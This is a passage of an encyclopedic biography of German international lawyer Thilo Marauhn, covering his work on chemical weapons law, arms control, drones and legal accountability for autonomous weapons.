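# Thilo Marauhn: international lawyer, arms control scholar and contributor to the law on autonomous weapons

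## Legal training and first work on chemical weapons, 1983–2001

Thilo Marauhn (born 1963) is a German international lawyer. He holds a chair at Justus Liebig University Giessen and heads the international law research group at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF). He is also president of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission (IHFFC), a standing body of 15 experts that can inquire into alleged serious violations of the laws of war. Readers interested in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, may come across him through a 2019 book chapter on "meaningful human control", the proposed requirement that humans keep enough control over a weapon's use of force.

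Marauhn worked on chemical weapons before he turned to autonomous weapons. His work on chemical weapons combined international humanitarian law and arms control law. *Bundesverdienstkreuz 1. Klasse für Prof. Thilo Marauhn* (2026), the University of Giessen's announcement of his Order of Merit, still lists both among his research fields.

### Rules on use and rules on weapons

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, taking part. Its core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which Additional Protocol I of 1977 supplements for international armed conflicts. The Protocol requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury and, in Article 90, provides for the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission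 (IHFFC). Article 36, which comes closest to regulating weapons before a war begins, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. But this review still concerns use, and the Protocol does not limit how many lawful weapons a state may store.

Arms control law limits which weapons states may develop, own, transfer or use, and provides for checking compliance. It applies in peacetime as well as in war, so a state can breach it by producing banned weapons before any fighting starts. Because such breaches are hard to see from outside, many arms control treaties require declarations and inspections. They also need a way to decide what a suspicious finding means.

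The ban on using chemical weapons came before the ban on producing them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited gas warfare after the First World War, but it did not prohibit developing or producing the weapons, as Maskell notes in *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban* (2026). A state could therefore keep a full arsenal without breaching the Protocol. Marauhn (1992) argued in *The Implementation of Disarmament and Arms Control Obligations Imposed upon Iraq* that even a state that breaches the ban on use does not thereby come under a duty to stop producing or stockpiling the weapons. The International Court of Justice stated the default rule in its Nicaragua judgment of 1986, which held that international law limits a state's armaments only if that state has accepted the limit.

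States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. Brauch followed this process in *Weltweite Abschaffung der Chemiewaffen in Sicht* (1997). The Convention forbids members to develop, produce, acquire, keep or transfer chemical weapons, as well as to use them. Members must destroy the weapons they have and admit inspectors from a new organisation in The Hague. In *The Prohibition to Use Chemical Weapons* (2014), Marauhn argued that the Convention also strengthened the old ban on use by widening it and linking it to disarmament and arms control.

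By 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had finished destroying the arsenals they had declared, according to the Fritz Haber Institute's *Book Release* (2026). This did not cover the weapons of states outside the convention or any that members had failed to declare. Syria had not yet joined when sarin-filled rockets hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus in August 2013. Writing against the background of that attack, Marauhn argued that the effectiveness of the whole body of law depended on its becoming universal.

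### Heidelberg and the disarmament of Iraq

Marauhn combined law with international relations as a student. He studied in Mannheim from 1983 to 1985, spent a year at the University College of Wales in Aberystwyth and a year in Bonn, and then studied in Heidelberg from 1987 to 1990, according to the University of Giessen's profile, *Prof. Dr. Thilo Marauhn*. He earned a diploma in international law and relations in Wales, according to PRIF's profile, *Prof. Dr Thilo Marauhn*. In 1990 he passed the first state examination, which concludes a German law degree, and joined the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law in Heidelberg, where he stayed until 2001.

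In the Iraq article, written in about his second year at the institute, Marauhn already asked most of the questions he would later ask about treaties. After the war over Kuwait, Security Council resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons capability. Marauhn classed the duty to destroy existing weapons as disarmament and the duty not to develop or acquire new ones as arms control.

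The destruction of Iraq's chemical weapons was proceeding slowly. Between February and March 1992, the first chemical weapons destruction team disposed of 463 rockets and about 2.5 tons of the nerve agent sarin. Monitoring Iraq's industry was harder because many chemicals used in weapons also have civilian uses. Inspectors had to track permitted activities, which required regular and truthful data from Iraq. In April 1992 they still did not have enough data to start the monitoring programme.

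Marauhn drew several lessons for arms control in general. An inspecting body should not rely only on the suspect state's own reports and on-site inspections. The accused state should have a hearing before anyone declares a violation. The Security Council had given Iraq one, although no specific provision of the UN Charter required it to, and Marauhn thought this could become a general rule. Destroying weapons also raises questions of environmental law, and in 1994 he and Ulrich Beyerlin published a short book on the conflict between the two. To limit costs, he wanted states to work out how to confine verification to what is absolutely necessary, "rather than verify as much as possible".

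That last piece of advice looks weaker in hindsight, at least for a state determined to hide its weapons. Marauhn noted that, as of February 1992, inspectors had found no evidence of a system for producing biological weapons in Iraq. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced them. He had warned in the article that some states would try to cheat, and that Iraq's situation might differ from the ordinary treaty case. Still, it is hard to know in advance how much checking is "necessary" to find what a government has hidden.

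Marauhn also argued in the article that the Security Council's measures had to be proportional. He thought that completely one-sided disarmament, with no regard for Iraq's legitimate security interests, would have exceeded the Council's powers. The resolution partly met this concern by describing Iraq's disarmament as a step towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction and a global ban on chemical weapons.

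### The thesis on Germany's renunciation

Germany was an older case of the same kind, in which the victors of a war had disarmed one particular state and a general treaty later covered the same subject. Marauhn wrote his doctoral thesis on this case, and Heidelberg passed it with its highest distinction in 1994. Springer published it that year as *Der deutsche Chemiewaffen-Verzicht* ("Germany's renunciation of chemical weapons"). The fullest published account of its argument is Brauch's review in *Literaturhinweise* (1995), in the journal *Vereinte Nationen*. In the thesis, Marauhn examines which preventive rules on chemical weapons international law imposes on united Germany. He had to go back to 1945 because later rules had been added to earlier ones without always replacing them. Nearly half the book deals with the years up to 1990.

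The first layer was occupation law, in which Germany had no say. After the Potsdam Agreement of 1945, the Allied Control Council issued Law No. 25, on scientific research, and Law No. 43, on war materials. Law No. 43 banned the manufacture, import, transport and storage of such materials.

In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The declaration became part of the treaty framework of the Western European Union (WEU), a defence organisation of Western European states. In return, West Germany regained sovereignty and joined NATO. The declaration was narrower than the occupation rules had been. Kelle, in *Preventing Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, cites Marauhn's book for the point that the declaration covered only production on German territory. The Geneva Protocol already prohibited the use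 of chemical weapons, but the declaration did not prevent the government from developing them or obtaining them from abroad.

The government closed this gap in 1972, though only by declaration. When it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, it stated that it would also not develop, acquire or keep chemical weapons under its control, and that this had long been its policy. Kelle points out that no international commitment required this at the time and that no German statute put it into domestic law. The War Weapons Control Act of 1961 required German citizens to have a licence for most dealings with chemical weapons but did not prohibit them outright. After a series of export scandals, a reform in 1990 finally made it a crime to develop, trade in, acquire or transport such weapons, including for Germans acting abroad.

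In the Two Plus Four Treaty of September 1990, the two German states agreed with France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States on the external terms of German unification. Both German governments reaffirmed their renunciation of the manufacture, possession and control of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and declared that united Germany would abide by it. The binding treaty thus covered possession, which the 1954 promise had left out. The renunciation still applied only to Germany, however, and the treaty created no inspectorate to check compliance.

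The 1993 Convention put Germany under the same rules as every other member and defined chemical weapons more broadly than German law did. The War Weapons Control Act listed specific substances. Under the Convention's "general purpose criterion", any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in suitable types and quantities, so the ban also covers new agents that appear on no list. Germany's implementing act of August 1994 brought this definition into domestic law.

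That act delayed ratification, according to Kelle. The government had wanted to ratify early enough to help the Convention enter into force at the first possible date, two years after it opened for signature. But it had put the act before parliament together with the ratification bill, and the eastern German states objected to the act in the upper house. They feared the cost of clearing old chemical weapons, including any that former occupation forces had left behind. The states gave way in June 1994, when the federal government promised to pay, and Germany ratified the Convention on 12 August.

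According to Brauch's summary, Marauhn concluded by dividing this history into three phases, based on whose security the rules served. From 1945 to 1955 they were meant to provide security *from* Germany. The WEU rules added security *for* Germany. In the third phase, which began with the Two Plus Four Treaty and the Convention, the multilateral system absorbed the special German one. Marauhn stressed that the renunciation now had several legal bases. The Two Plus Four Treaty had again established a special regime, which continued formally but in practice was merging into the Convention.

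Later events have mostly borne this out. The WEU closed in 2011, and Germany's duties on chemical weapons did not lessen, because the Convention already demanded more than the 1954 promise had. The word "formally" still matters, though. A member may leave the Convention on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, whereas the Two Plus Four Treaty has no withdrawal clause. If Germany ever left the Convention, the older special rule would still bind it.

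Brauch reviewed the thesis together with Joachim Badelt's political study of the same subject and recommended both as required reading for disarmament experts. Badelt had found that West Germany could take the initiative in the Geneva negotiations only when the United States had no other priorities and France and Britain were likely to support it. His finding helps correct a purely legal history, in which Germany's declarations can look like free choices.

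### Europe, inspections and social rights

Marauhn's next degree, a Master of Philosophy from the University of Wales in 1995, also focused on the WEU. According to the Asser Institute's profile, *Prof. Dr Thilo Marauhn*, the degree's subject was the formation of a "European Security and Defence Identity", the 1990s term for the aim of enabling Western European states to act together on defence. A book on the evolving relationship between the WEU and the European Union followed in 1996. In 1995 he also joined the German Red Cross's advisory committee on international humanitarian law.

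He continued to write about the Chemical Weapons Convention, now focusing on how officials and companies had to put it into practice. He contributed three chapters to a 1998 volume edited by Michael Bothe, Natalino Ronzitti and Allan Rosas. Two were *Routine Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, on the regular checks at declared sites, and *National Regulations on Export Controls and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The third dealt with implementation in the European Economic Community, where trade policy was largely set in common while arms control remained with the member states.

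Kelle describes two disputes over these subjects in the Convention's first years. One concerned exports of certain chemicals to countries outside the Convention. Germany insisted that the receiving country's government certify their peaceful use. Some other members accepted a statement from the customer, and German companies complained that they were losing business. In January 1998 the Convention's Executive Council decided in favour of government certificates.

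The other dispute was about fairness in routine inspections. Inspectors were returning to German chemical plants before they had made first visits to comparable plants in the United States, which was late in declaring its industry. Germany and a few other states pressed for a cap. The members agreed that in 1999 no more than 38 inspections of this class would go to states that had already declared their plants, and that 50 would be reserved for states that were late in doing so.

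In 2000 Goethe University Frankfurt, where Marauhn had taught part-time since 1995, awarded him his last academic qualification, the *habilitation*. This German post-doctoral qualification traditionally opens the way to a professorship. It normally requires a second large thesis and confers the right to teach in named subjects, in his case public law, European law, international law and comparative law. His thesis was on fundamental social rights, such as a right to social security, rather than weapons. German constitutional lawyers usually distinguish basic rights, which a person can enforce in court, from state objectives, which oblige the government to pursue a goal but give nobody a legal claim, and they have often treated social guarantees as state objectives. Marauhn proposed to reconstruct social rights as a category of legal norm, and in his subtitle he announced a critique of the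 conventional distinction. The university gave the work its Werner Pünder Prize.

In 2001 he became professor of European law at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. He accepted the Giessen chair in August and left within the year.

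## The Giessen chair and research in Frankfurt and The Hague, 2001–2026

Marauhn has held the Giessen chair for 25 years. According to PRIF's profile, he declined a professorship in Basel in 2014. He was dean of the law faculty from 2006 to 2009 and served twice in the university's senate. He won teaching prizes in 2003 and 2010, the second for a Refugee Law Clinic, in which students advise real clients under supervision. He has been academic director of the University of Giessen's international summer university since 2005, and in 2009 he became co-director of a German-American summer school in international and comparative law.

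His research at Giessen covered many subjects besides weapons. From 2008 to 2011 he was a project leader in an EU-funded study of the privatisation of war, which dealt with the EU's role in securing compliance with IHL and human rights. He helped found CAPAZ, a German-Colombian peace institute. The University of Giessen's *Uni.-Prof. Dr. Thilo Marauhn* also lists projects on antisemitism from the perspective of law and on the development of legal remedies after the Holocaust.

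Since 2001 he has also been a permanent guest professor in Lucerne, Switzerland. The post is in constitutional theory, but for years he has lectured there every autumn on international environmental law, according to the University of Lucerne's *Bundesverdienstkreuz für Thilo Marauhn*. He wrote about that subject with Ulrich Beyerlin in the 1990s. Environmental treaties often start as a general framework to which states later add stricter protocols, and Marauhn later recommended repairing arms control treaties in a similar way.

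### International law at a peace research institute

PRIF's researchers study the causes of violent conflict and the conditions for peace. Marauhn sat on the institute's scientific advisory board from 2003 to 2013 and chaired it from 2006. In 2016 he became head of its research group on international law.

PRIF's *Public International Law*, an early description of the group, lists the group's subjects as the law of armed conflict and the legal instruments for peace and security, including arms control law. Its members are also interested in the sociology of international law and in empirical methods, so they study how diplomats, officials and courts use the law as well as what the treaties say. The programme leaves room for a lawyer's usual questions about what a rule requires and whether someone has broken it, and for the questions political scientists tend to ask about why states agree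 to a rule and when they keep it.

One early project concerned United Nations police. The UN had sent police officers on peacekeeping missions since the 1960s, but their number grew from 44 in 1990 to 13,122 in 2015. The Security Council held its first meeting on policing only in November 2014. A UN officer who arrests a suspect abroad needs a legal basis, which might be the Security Council's mandate, the host state's consent or that state's own law. The researchers set out to identify this basis, clarify the officers' legal status and review their instructions on detention and the use of force. They also asked whether policing had become a separate part of peacekeeping, alongside soldiers and civilian staff. In 2019 Marauhn and Judith Thorn published a related chapter on human rights during German police missions abroad.

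Marauhn's Giessen chair hosted a longer project on collective security, under which states agree to treat a threat to one of them as a concern of all, as in the League of Nations and later the UN. The project was part of "Dynamics of Security", a joint research initiative of the universities of Giessen and Marburg that began in 2014 and grew to include nineteen projects and more than 70 researchers. The researchers studied securitisation, the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. Marauhn's team applied this idea to the history of international law, asking whether, and under what conditions, seeing international relations as a security problem had led states to create legal rules and institutions and to organise their security together.

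The researchers studied the first international organisations of the nineteenth century, such as the commission for navigation on the Rhine, and the first university chairs in international law. States had commercial reasons for keeping a river open, so the existence of a river commission does not prove that they were thinking about security. The team therefore had to find out whether people at the time saw the new institutions as improving security. The project was also relevant to the present, because states seemed to be turning back to bilateral and regional arrangements. The German Research Foundation funded the work until the end of 2025.

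In 2021 Marauhn published a related chapter on the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, *How Many Deaths Can Art. 2 (4) UN Charter Die?* Lawyers have argued over whether that article is dead since at least 1970, when the American scholar Thomas Franck asked who had killed it.

Some of PRIF's legal work is for a wider public. Each year it and three other German institutes publish a peace report, the *Friedensgutachten*. For the 2017 edition, Marauhn and Thorn wrote a chapter on the pressure facing IHL and the law on keeping the peace. In 2019 he and 12 others wrote a chapter on the UN and where German engagement there was worthwhile.

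### The chair in The Hague and the invasion of Ukraine

In September 2021 Marauhn took up a professorship of international arms control law in the Netherlands, supported by the Dutch foreign ministry. The post belonged to the University of Amsterdam, but he worked at the Asser Institute, a centre for international and European law in The Hague. According to the institute's *Thilo Marauhn appointed extraordinary professor of international arms control law* (2021), no other Dutch university or research institute had a regular programme in the subject, and the chair was a way to preserve the knowledge in the country. His tasks included supervising doctoral students, building a national research network and playing a leading part in an annual course with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. The institute's director hoped that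 he would also work with its researchers on artificial intelligence in weapons.

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine five months later, on 24 February 2022. That day Marauhn and six colleagues published *Frieden am Ende?* ("Is peace at an end?") on the PRIF Blog, about the escalation and the role of peace policy. On 11 March he and nine colleagues published a second piece, on the capabilities Germany needed to secure peace. Chancellor Olaf Scholz had by then promised the armed forces an extra 100 billion euros. Marauhn and his colleagues discussed the war as a turning point in German policy and weighed the planned military spending against civilian means such as diplomacy, development cooperation, humanitarian aid and crisis prevention, according to PRIF's *Neue Blogreihe zum Ukrainekrieg des Leibniz-Institut Hessische Stiftung Friedens- und Konfliktforschung* (2022).

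Marauhn gave his own view in the Asser Institute's *Interview arms control law chair Thilo Marauhn* (2022), which appeared four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. He said many decision-makers had naively believed in peace after the Cold War without caring enough about security threats, and had given up arms control agreements as a result. His example was the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which set equal limits on the conventional military equipment of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and attempts to adapt the treaty failed. Marauhn thought an adapted version would have eased the tensions between Russia and Ukraine and reduced the risk of war.

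That is hard to prove, and naivety explains only part of what happened. States signed an adapted treaty in 1999, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and Russia suspended the original treaty in 2007. A government preparing an attack could have suspended an adapted treaty too. Still, working limits and inspections would have made the Russian build-up of 2021 harder to explain away.

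Marauhn considered renegotiating the old treaties complex and unpromising, and advised against it. He wanted to keep them as a baseline, so that states would not fall behind what they had already agreed, and to supplement them with new agreements. His model was the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982. Western states disliked its chapter on the deep seabed, so in 1994 states adopted an "implementation agreement" that changed the chapter in substance without formally amending the Convention's text. This technique works only if states want a deal, as they did in 1994, when the industrialised countries wanted a convention they could join and most other states wanted them to join. Marauhn said that the political climate of 2022 did not favour negotiating new agreements.

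He also proposed that arms control lawyers look at managing risks as well as at prohibitions because, in his view, states had developed both arms control law and IHL only after catastrophes and could not stop new technologies from emerging. He added that whether a technology is good or bad depends on people. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion reflects a similar idea, since it depends on the holder's intentions. One drawback of risk management is that governments can argue for years about how much risk is acceptable, whereas under a ban inspectors can look for a forbidden weapon.

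Marauhn thought lawyers could supply "the instruments that politicians can use" for arms control, but he did not expect them to solve the problem. He counted on the public to press for change, as it had in the peace movement of the 1980s and the campaign behind the 1997 landmine ban. He said activists were now also taking international law to national courts, and mentioned a German constitutional complaint, in which he was involved, over American drone strikes in Yemen. He said international law had once belonged to diplomats and a few professors and was now in the hands of the people. *Remarks and Questions by Thilo Marauhn* (2023) introduced a closing plenary at an American Society of International Law meeting with a similar theme, "Personalizing International Law".

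Public pressure does not always sway governments that feel threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they saw Russia as a danger.

### New technologies and informal rules

Marauhn said in the same interview that lawyers needed help from social scientists and engineers to make progress on arms control. He now takes part in the Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR), which brings these fields together. PRIF, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Giessen set it up in 2023, with German Foreign Office funding that runs until December 2026. Christopher Daase, the political scientist who leads the project, said in PRIF's *Neue Technologien verstehen und Rüstungskontrolle stärken* (2023) that scientific and technical competence is indispensable for arms control.

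One CNTR group studies biological and chemical weapons, and another studies technologies that could upset the balance of military power, such as hypersonic missiles, military AI and quantum computers. A further research area covers arms control law. According to PRIF's *Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR)*, numerical limits, on which the CFE Treaty depended, are difficult or virtually impossible to apply to any of the technologies the second group studies. Inspectors can count the tanks in a depot, but they cannot tell from the outside what software a vehicle is running, and its owner can change the software after they leave. CNTR's researchers are therefore looking for checks that suit the new technologies, and for ways these technologies could help inspectors.

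With CBWNet, a project on strengthening the norms against chemical and biological weapons, Marauhn returned to the subject of his doctoral thesis. The repeated use of chemical weapons in Syria had challenged these norms, according to IFSH's *The CBW network for a comprehensive reinforcement of norms*. Marauhn led the Giessen part of the project from April 2022 to March 2026, alongside teams at PRIF and two Hamburg institutes. CBWNet members also wrote about current events, and in March 2022 Marauhn and seven co-authors published a piece on Russia's allegations of biological weapons activities in Ukraine.

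The Giessen team worked on "multinormativity", the way in which different kinds of rules exist side by side. A treaty is legally binding and a political commitment is not, but both may affect what a government does. A similar idea was behind the event that concluded Marauhn's professorship in The Hague on 24 September 2026. (The Asser Institute's profile still describes him as holding the post, but the University of Giessen dates it from 2021 to 2026.)

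The Asser Institute's *Beyond traditional arms control* (2026) described a weakening web of agreements. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had expired, violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention had been documented, and the Biological Weapons Convention still lacked a verification system. The paper argued that restraint had not disappeared, and that political norms and informal arrangements helped to explain it alongside formal law. This is a reasonable way to study a period in which states conclude few treaties. But informal norms cannot do everything that Marauhn had asked of arms control in his article on Iraq. They give inspectors no right of entry and usually include no procedure for hearing an accused state.

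### Advisory work and the Order of Merit

Marauhn sat on the scientific advisory board of Germany's development ministry from 2002 to 2009 and chaired it for the last three of those years. He was also a member of the German Foreign Office's advisory board on UN policy from 2008 to 2018.

His longest service has been on the German Committee for International Humanitarian Law, an advisory body he joined in 1995. He became its deputy chair in 2011 and its chair in 2014. The committee brings together federal ministries, the German Red Cross and scholars. This is useful because no single ministry is responsible for all of IHL. The defence ministry trains soldiers in it, the justice ministry works on the criminal law for war crimes, and the Foreign Office negotiates treaties. The Red Cross has a statutory task of spreading knowledge of IHL. Because the committee is a forum for exchange, outsiders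 cannot easily tell how far its chair has influenced government policy.

On 9 November 2026 Marauhn received the Order of Merit of the Federal Republic of Germany, First Class, the third-lowest of the order's eight grades, in Berlin. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier had awarded it, and Julia Monar, head of the Foreign Office's legal department, presented it. Her ministry had long worked with him, funding CNTR and CAPAZ and taking his advice on the UN. According to PRIF's *Forschung und Engagement für das Völkerrecht* (2026), Monar said he had earned the award for his services to IHL and stressed his more than 30 years on the German committee. The University of Giessen reported that she particularly praised his efforts to maintain minimum standards in armed conflict. The university also cited his scholarship and his presidency of the IHFFC.

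## From armed drones to autonomous weapons, 2010–2026

### Drones with a pilot

Marauhn worked on armed drones before turning to autonomous weapons. The German Foundation for Peace Research funded a project he led from May 2010 to June 2012 on how international law could contain unmanned armed systems. The United States was then using armed drones in Pakistan and Yemen, and German politicians were arguing about whether their own forces should have them. In September 2012 the foundation presented the subject to members of parliament at an evening event in Berlin. It published the talks in *Unbemannte bewaffnete Systeme* (2013), which includes a piece by Marauhn on armed drones under existing international law.

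Lawyers who worked on drones in these years concluded that an armed drone is legally a military aircraft and that the usual principles of international humanitarian law apply to its use. In *Tagungsbericht über die internationale wissenschaftliche Tagung „Dehumanization of Warfare“*, a report on a conference in Frankfurt (Oder), Singer and Neugebauer (2015) cited Marauhn's project among the studies from which settled views were emerging.

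It was harder to say which body of law applied. A research paper for the Bundestag, the German parliament, cited Marauhn and explained that judging whether a drone strike is lawful requires first identifying the type of conflict and the parties to it. In an armed conflict, soldiers may kill an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows a state to kill only as a last resort to protect life. A strike that is lawful in one country may therefore be unlawful across the border. The constitutional complaint over American strikes in Yemen, in which Marauhn was involved, also depended on such questions. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected it in July 2025, though it accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from systematic breaches of international law.

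The Bundestag invited Marauhn and other experts to a four-hour hearing of its defence committee on 30 June 2014 about drones that could fight as well as observe (Bundestag 2014). Marxsen's *Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Anhörung*, written for a later hearing on arming the German forces' drones, found no general ban on acquiring or using armed drones. He limited this conclusion to drones steered by a human and did not address automatic weapons.

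Marxsen had good reason to separate remotely piloted drones from autonomous weapons, because the rules on attack impose duties on people. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and call the attack off if either judgment proves wrong. A remote drone pilot can do all this while watching the target on a screen, even from another continent. With an autonomous weapon, people still choose the kind of target, the area and the time, but nobody has to look at the particular vehicle or person before the weapon strikes.

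Pacholska (2022) explained in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that existing systems choose targets by comparing shapes, heat, radar emissions and other signals with a library of patterns that humans have defined. Naval guns such as the Dutch Goalkeeper do this to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to stop. She kept the term "fully autonomous" for a weapon that could change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework, and wrote that no such weapon existed.

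In a doctoral thesis at Giessen, *Humanitär-völkerrechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für den Einsatz luftgestützter unbemannter militärischer Kampfsysteme im bewaffneten Konflikt*, Stroh (2016) examined the law on unmanned combat aircraft. Stroh thanked Marauhn and opened with a line from the film *The Matrix Reloaded* in which an old man wonders what control is. By the time the faculty accepted the thesis in the winter of 2014–2015, diplomats in Geneva were also asking what control is.

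### The 2014 talk in Geneva

Governments first met to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) from 13 to 16 May 2014. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Marauhn spoke on 15 May. According to the programme, the United Nations' *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2014), his panel was to discuss how LAWS could affect responsibility and accountability for violations of international law.

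Many people feared an accountability gap, in which no one can be held responsible when an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm. Bonnie Docherty delivered Human Rights Watch's *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Informal Meeting of Experts* (2014) in the same session. The organisation accepted that a court could presumably convict someone who deliberately misused such a weapon, but it seriously doubted that accountability would be meaningful in other cases.

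Marauhn was more confident in the existing law. The fullest account of his talk comes from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban. He discussed state responsibility and individual criminal accountability, and said the issue was primarily command and control rather than technology. Armed forces already have rules on who orders, carries out and supervises an attack. An investigator who accepts Marauhn's view would start by looking for those people, and would not need to consider whether the machine itself was responsible.

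He said the decisive point for establishing responsibility was "the launching of the attack". He concluded that the programmer, the commander or a civilian supervisor would not escape IHL or criminal law.

This choice of moment matters because people make every decision before the launch, including the decision to let an autonomous weapon find its own target, but afterwards the weapon may hit something that nobody chose. The argument also treats autonomous weapons much like existing ones. In the discussion, Australia asked about command responsibility when a present-day guided weapon behaves unexpectedly and misses. Few lawyers would say that a missile's guidance system relieves the officer who fired it of responsibility.

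The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars unconnected to the Red Cross, replied before the session ended. In the statement ICRAC (2014) published, David Akerson agreed with Marauhn that the law could establish accountability at the moment of release. But he objected that an autonomous weapon makes further decisions after the last human one, because the human has delegated some authority to it. He argued that the system operates under its own control even though people wrote its program, because the program is part of the system.

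Akerson also argued, on practical grounds, that autonomous systems are so complex that people cannot anticipate the conditions they will meet or predict their behaviour, even if nothing malfunctions. He added that humans would not necessarily write all the code, since software engineers were automating that work too. This was a forecast in 2014 and is now everyday practice. Akerson ended by asking whether the use of such weapons implied "a progressive release of control and responsibility from humans to machines".

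The campaign's account records no answer from Marauhn. In her summary the next day, Ambassador Yvette Stevens of Sierra Leone, who had chaired the session, mentioned a need to remedy the accountability gap. Marauhn had evidently not persuaded everyone that existing law was enough.

Akerson's point about the system's "own control" is the weaker of his two arguments. It describes how the weapon works, but the law gives weapons no duties, and the person who releases one is still bound by their own. Some lawyers have explored whether a weapon's operation could count as the weapon's own act, and Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examined this theory for war crimes. Unpredictability is a more serious problem, because criminal courts usually convict people only for what they intended or knew. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Geiss (2016) told a later CCW meeting that the traditional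 models of accountability presuppose some control or foreseeability, and that greater autonomy reduces both. He focused on state responsibility.

### An illustration: the wrong target an hour later

A hypothetical case makes the disagreement easier to judge. A commander orders an operator to release a munition that can circle over farmland for two hours and attack mobile rocket launchers. According to the commander's intelligence, there are launchers in the area and no civilian traffic. After an hour, out of radio contact, the munition dives on a truck loaded with irrigation pipes and kills the two farmers inside.

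The operator released the weapon but probably committed no war crime. The Statute of the International Criminal Court requires that the attacker intentionally directed the attack against civilians, and the operator meant to hit rocket launchers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2022), gives examples of criminal conduct, such as using an autonomous weapon with intent to attack protected people or knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought that operators often have too little control over such systems to meet the mental requirement. She also reported a wider reading, based on Additional Protocol I and the case law of the Yugoslavia tribunal, under which foreseeing and accepting the risk of hitting civilians is enough. Even on that reading, a prosecutor would have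 to show that the operator knew of such a risk and went ahead.

The commander bears more responsibility, because commanders can ask for test results before they choose a weapon. If the tests had shown that this munition often mistook long loads on trucks for launchers, sending it over farmland would have breached the duty to take precautions. Boutin noted the argument that a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon is reckless. The commander also chose a two-hour search without a radio link, so nobody could call off the attack when the truck appeared. Marauhn's argument relies on human decisions like these, made before the launch.

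Command responsibility is less useful here than its name suggests, because it makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The munition is not a subordinate, and the operator has committed no crime. A prosecutor would do better to charge the commander directly for giving the order.

If the tests had shown nothing wrong, the commander would probably be innocent too. Critics call this an accountability gap, which *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) describes as the difficulty of attributing war crimes to people who have little or no control over the targeting. The essay is a reply to the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who had answered the gap argument by comparing such errors with human mistakes. His comparison supports Marauhn's case, since a pilot who honestly took the pipes for rockets would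 not be a war criminal either. But unlike a pilot's mistake, which is usually a single event, a software fault can recur in every munition of the same type.

A state remains responsible when its armed forces use an autonomous weapon. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces, whether or not a court convicts any of them. Pacholska argued, much as Marauhn had, that the state always retains responsibility because a commander decides to authorise the weapon.

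The farmers' families would still have to show that the state had broken a rule. Pacholska found that the law had not settled whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the principle of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians. The few relevant decisions, including one by the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission in 2005, modestly supported the view that the principle has a mental element. If so, a state that took every feasible precaution and still killed the farmers would not have violated it. The state might pay their families without admitting liability, as states often do. Pacholska concluded that the difficulty comes from an old weakness in IHL rather than from artificial intelligence.

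The decision to release the weapon is therefore a good place to look for a responsible person, especially when the commander was careless. But it may turn out that nobody committed a crime, and even that the state did not break the law. ICRAC's argument is also limited, because a commander who knows that nobody can predict what the weapon will do has a strong reason not to release it, and is at fault for doing so anyway. The two positions differ mainly over a weapon that passes its tests and then fails in a way nobody foresaw.

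### The chapter on "meaningful human control"

Campaigners instead wanted to require "meaningful human control" over every weapon. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, keeping such control over decisions to attack was the main point of common ground at the 2014 meeting. Stop Killer Robots thought only India and the United States seemed hesitant. Christof Heyns, who sat on the same panel as Marauhn, called the concept a useful start for that stage of the debate.

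Marauhn seems to have been more sceptical. In their summary of the last panel at the 2015 conference, Singer and Neugebauer reported the view that the concept is unsuitable as a standard in IHL and that existing law has enough rules, even for cases in which events are separated in time and space. They did not name the speaker, but it was probably Marauhn, since he wrote the only chapter on the concept in the book that followed the conference, and it covers the same points.

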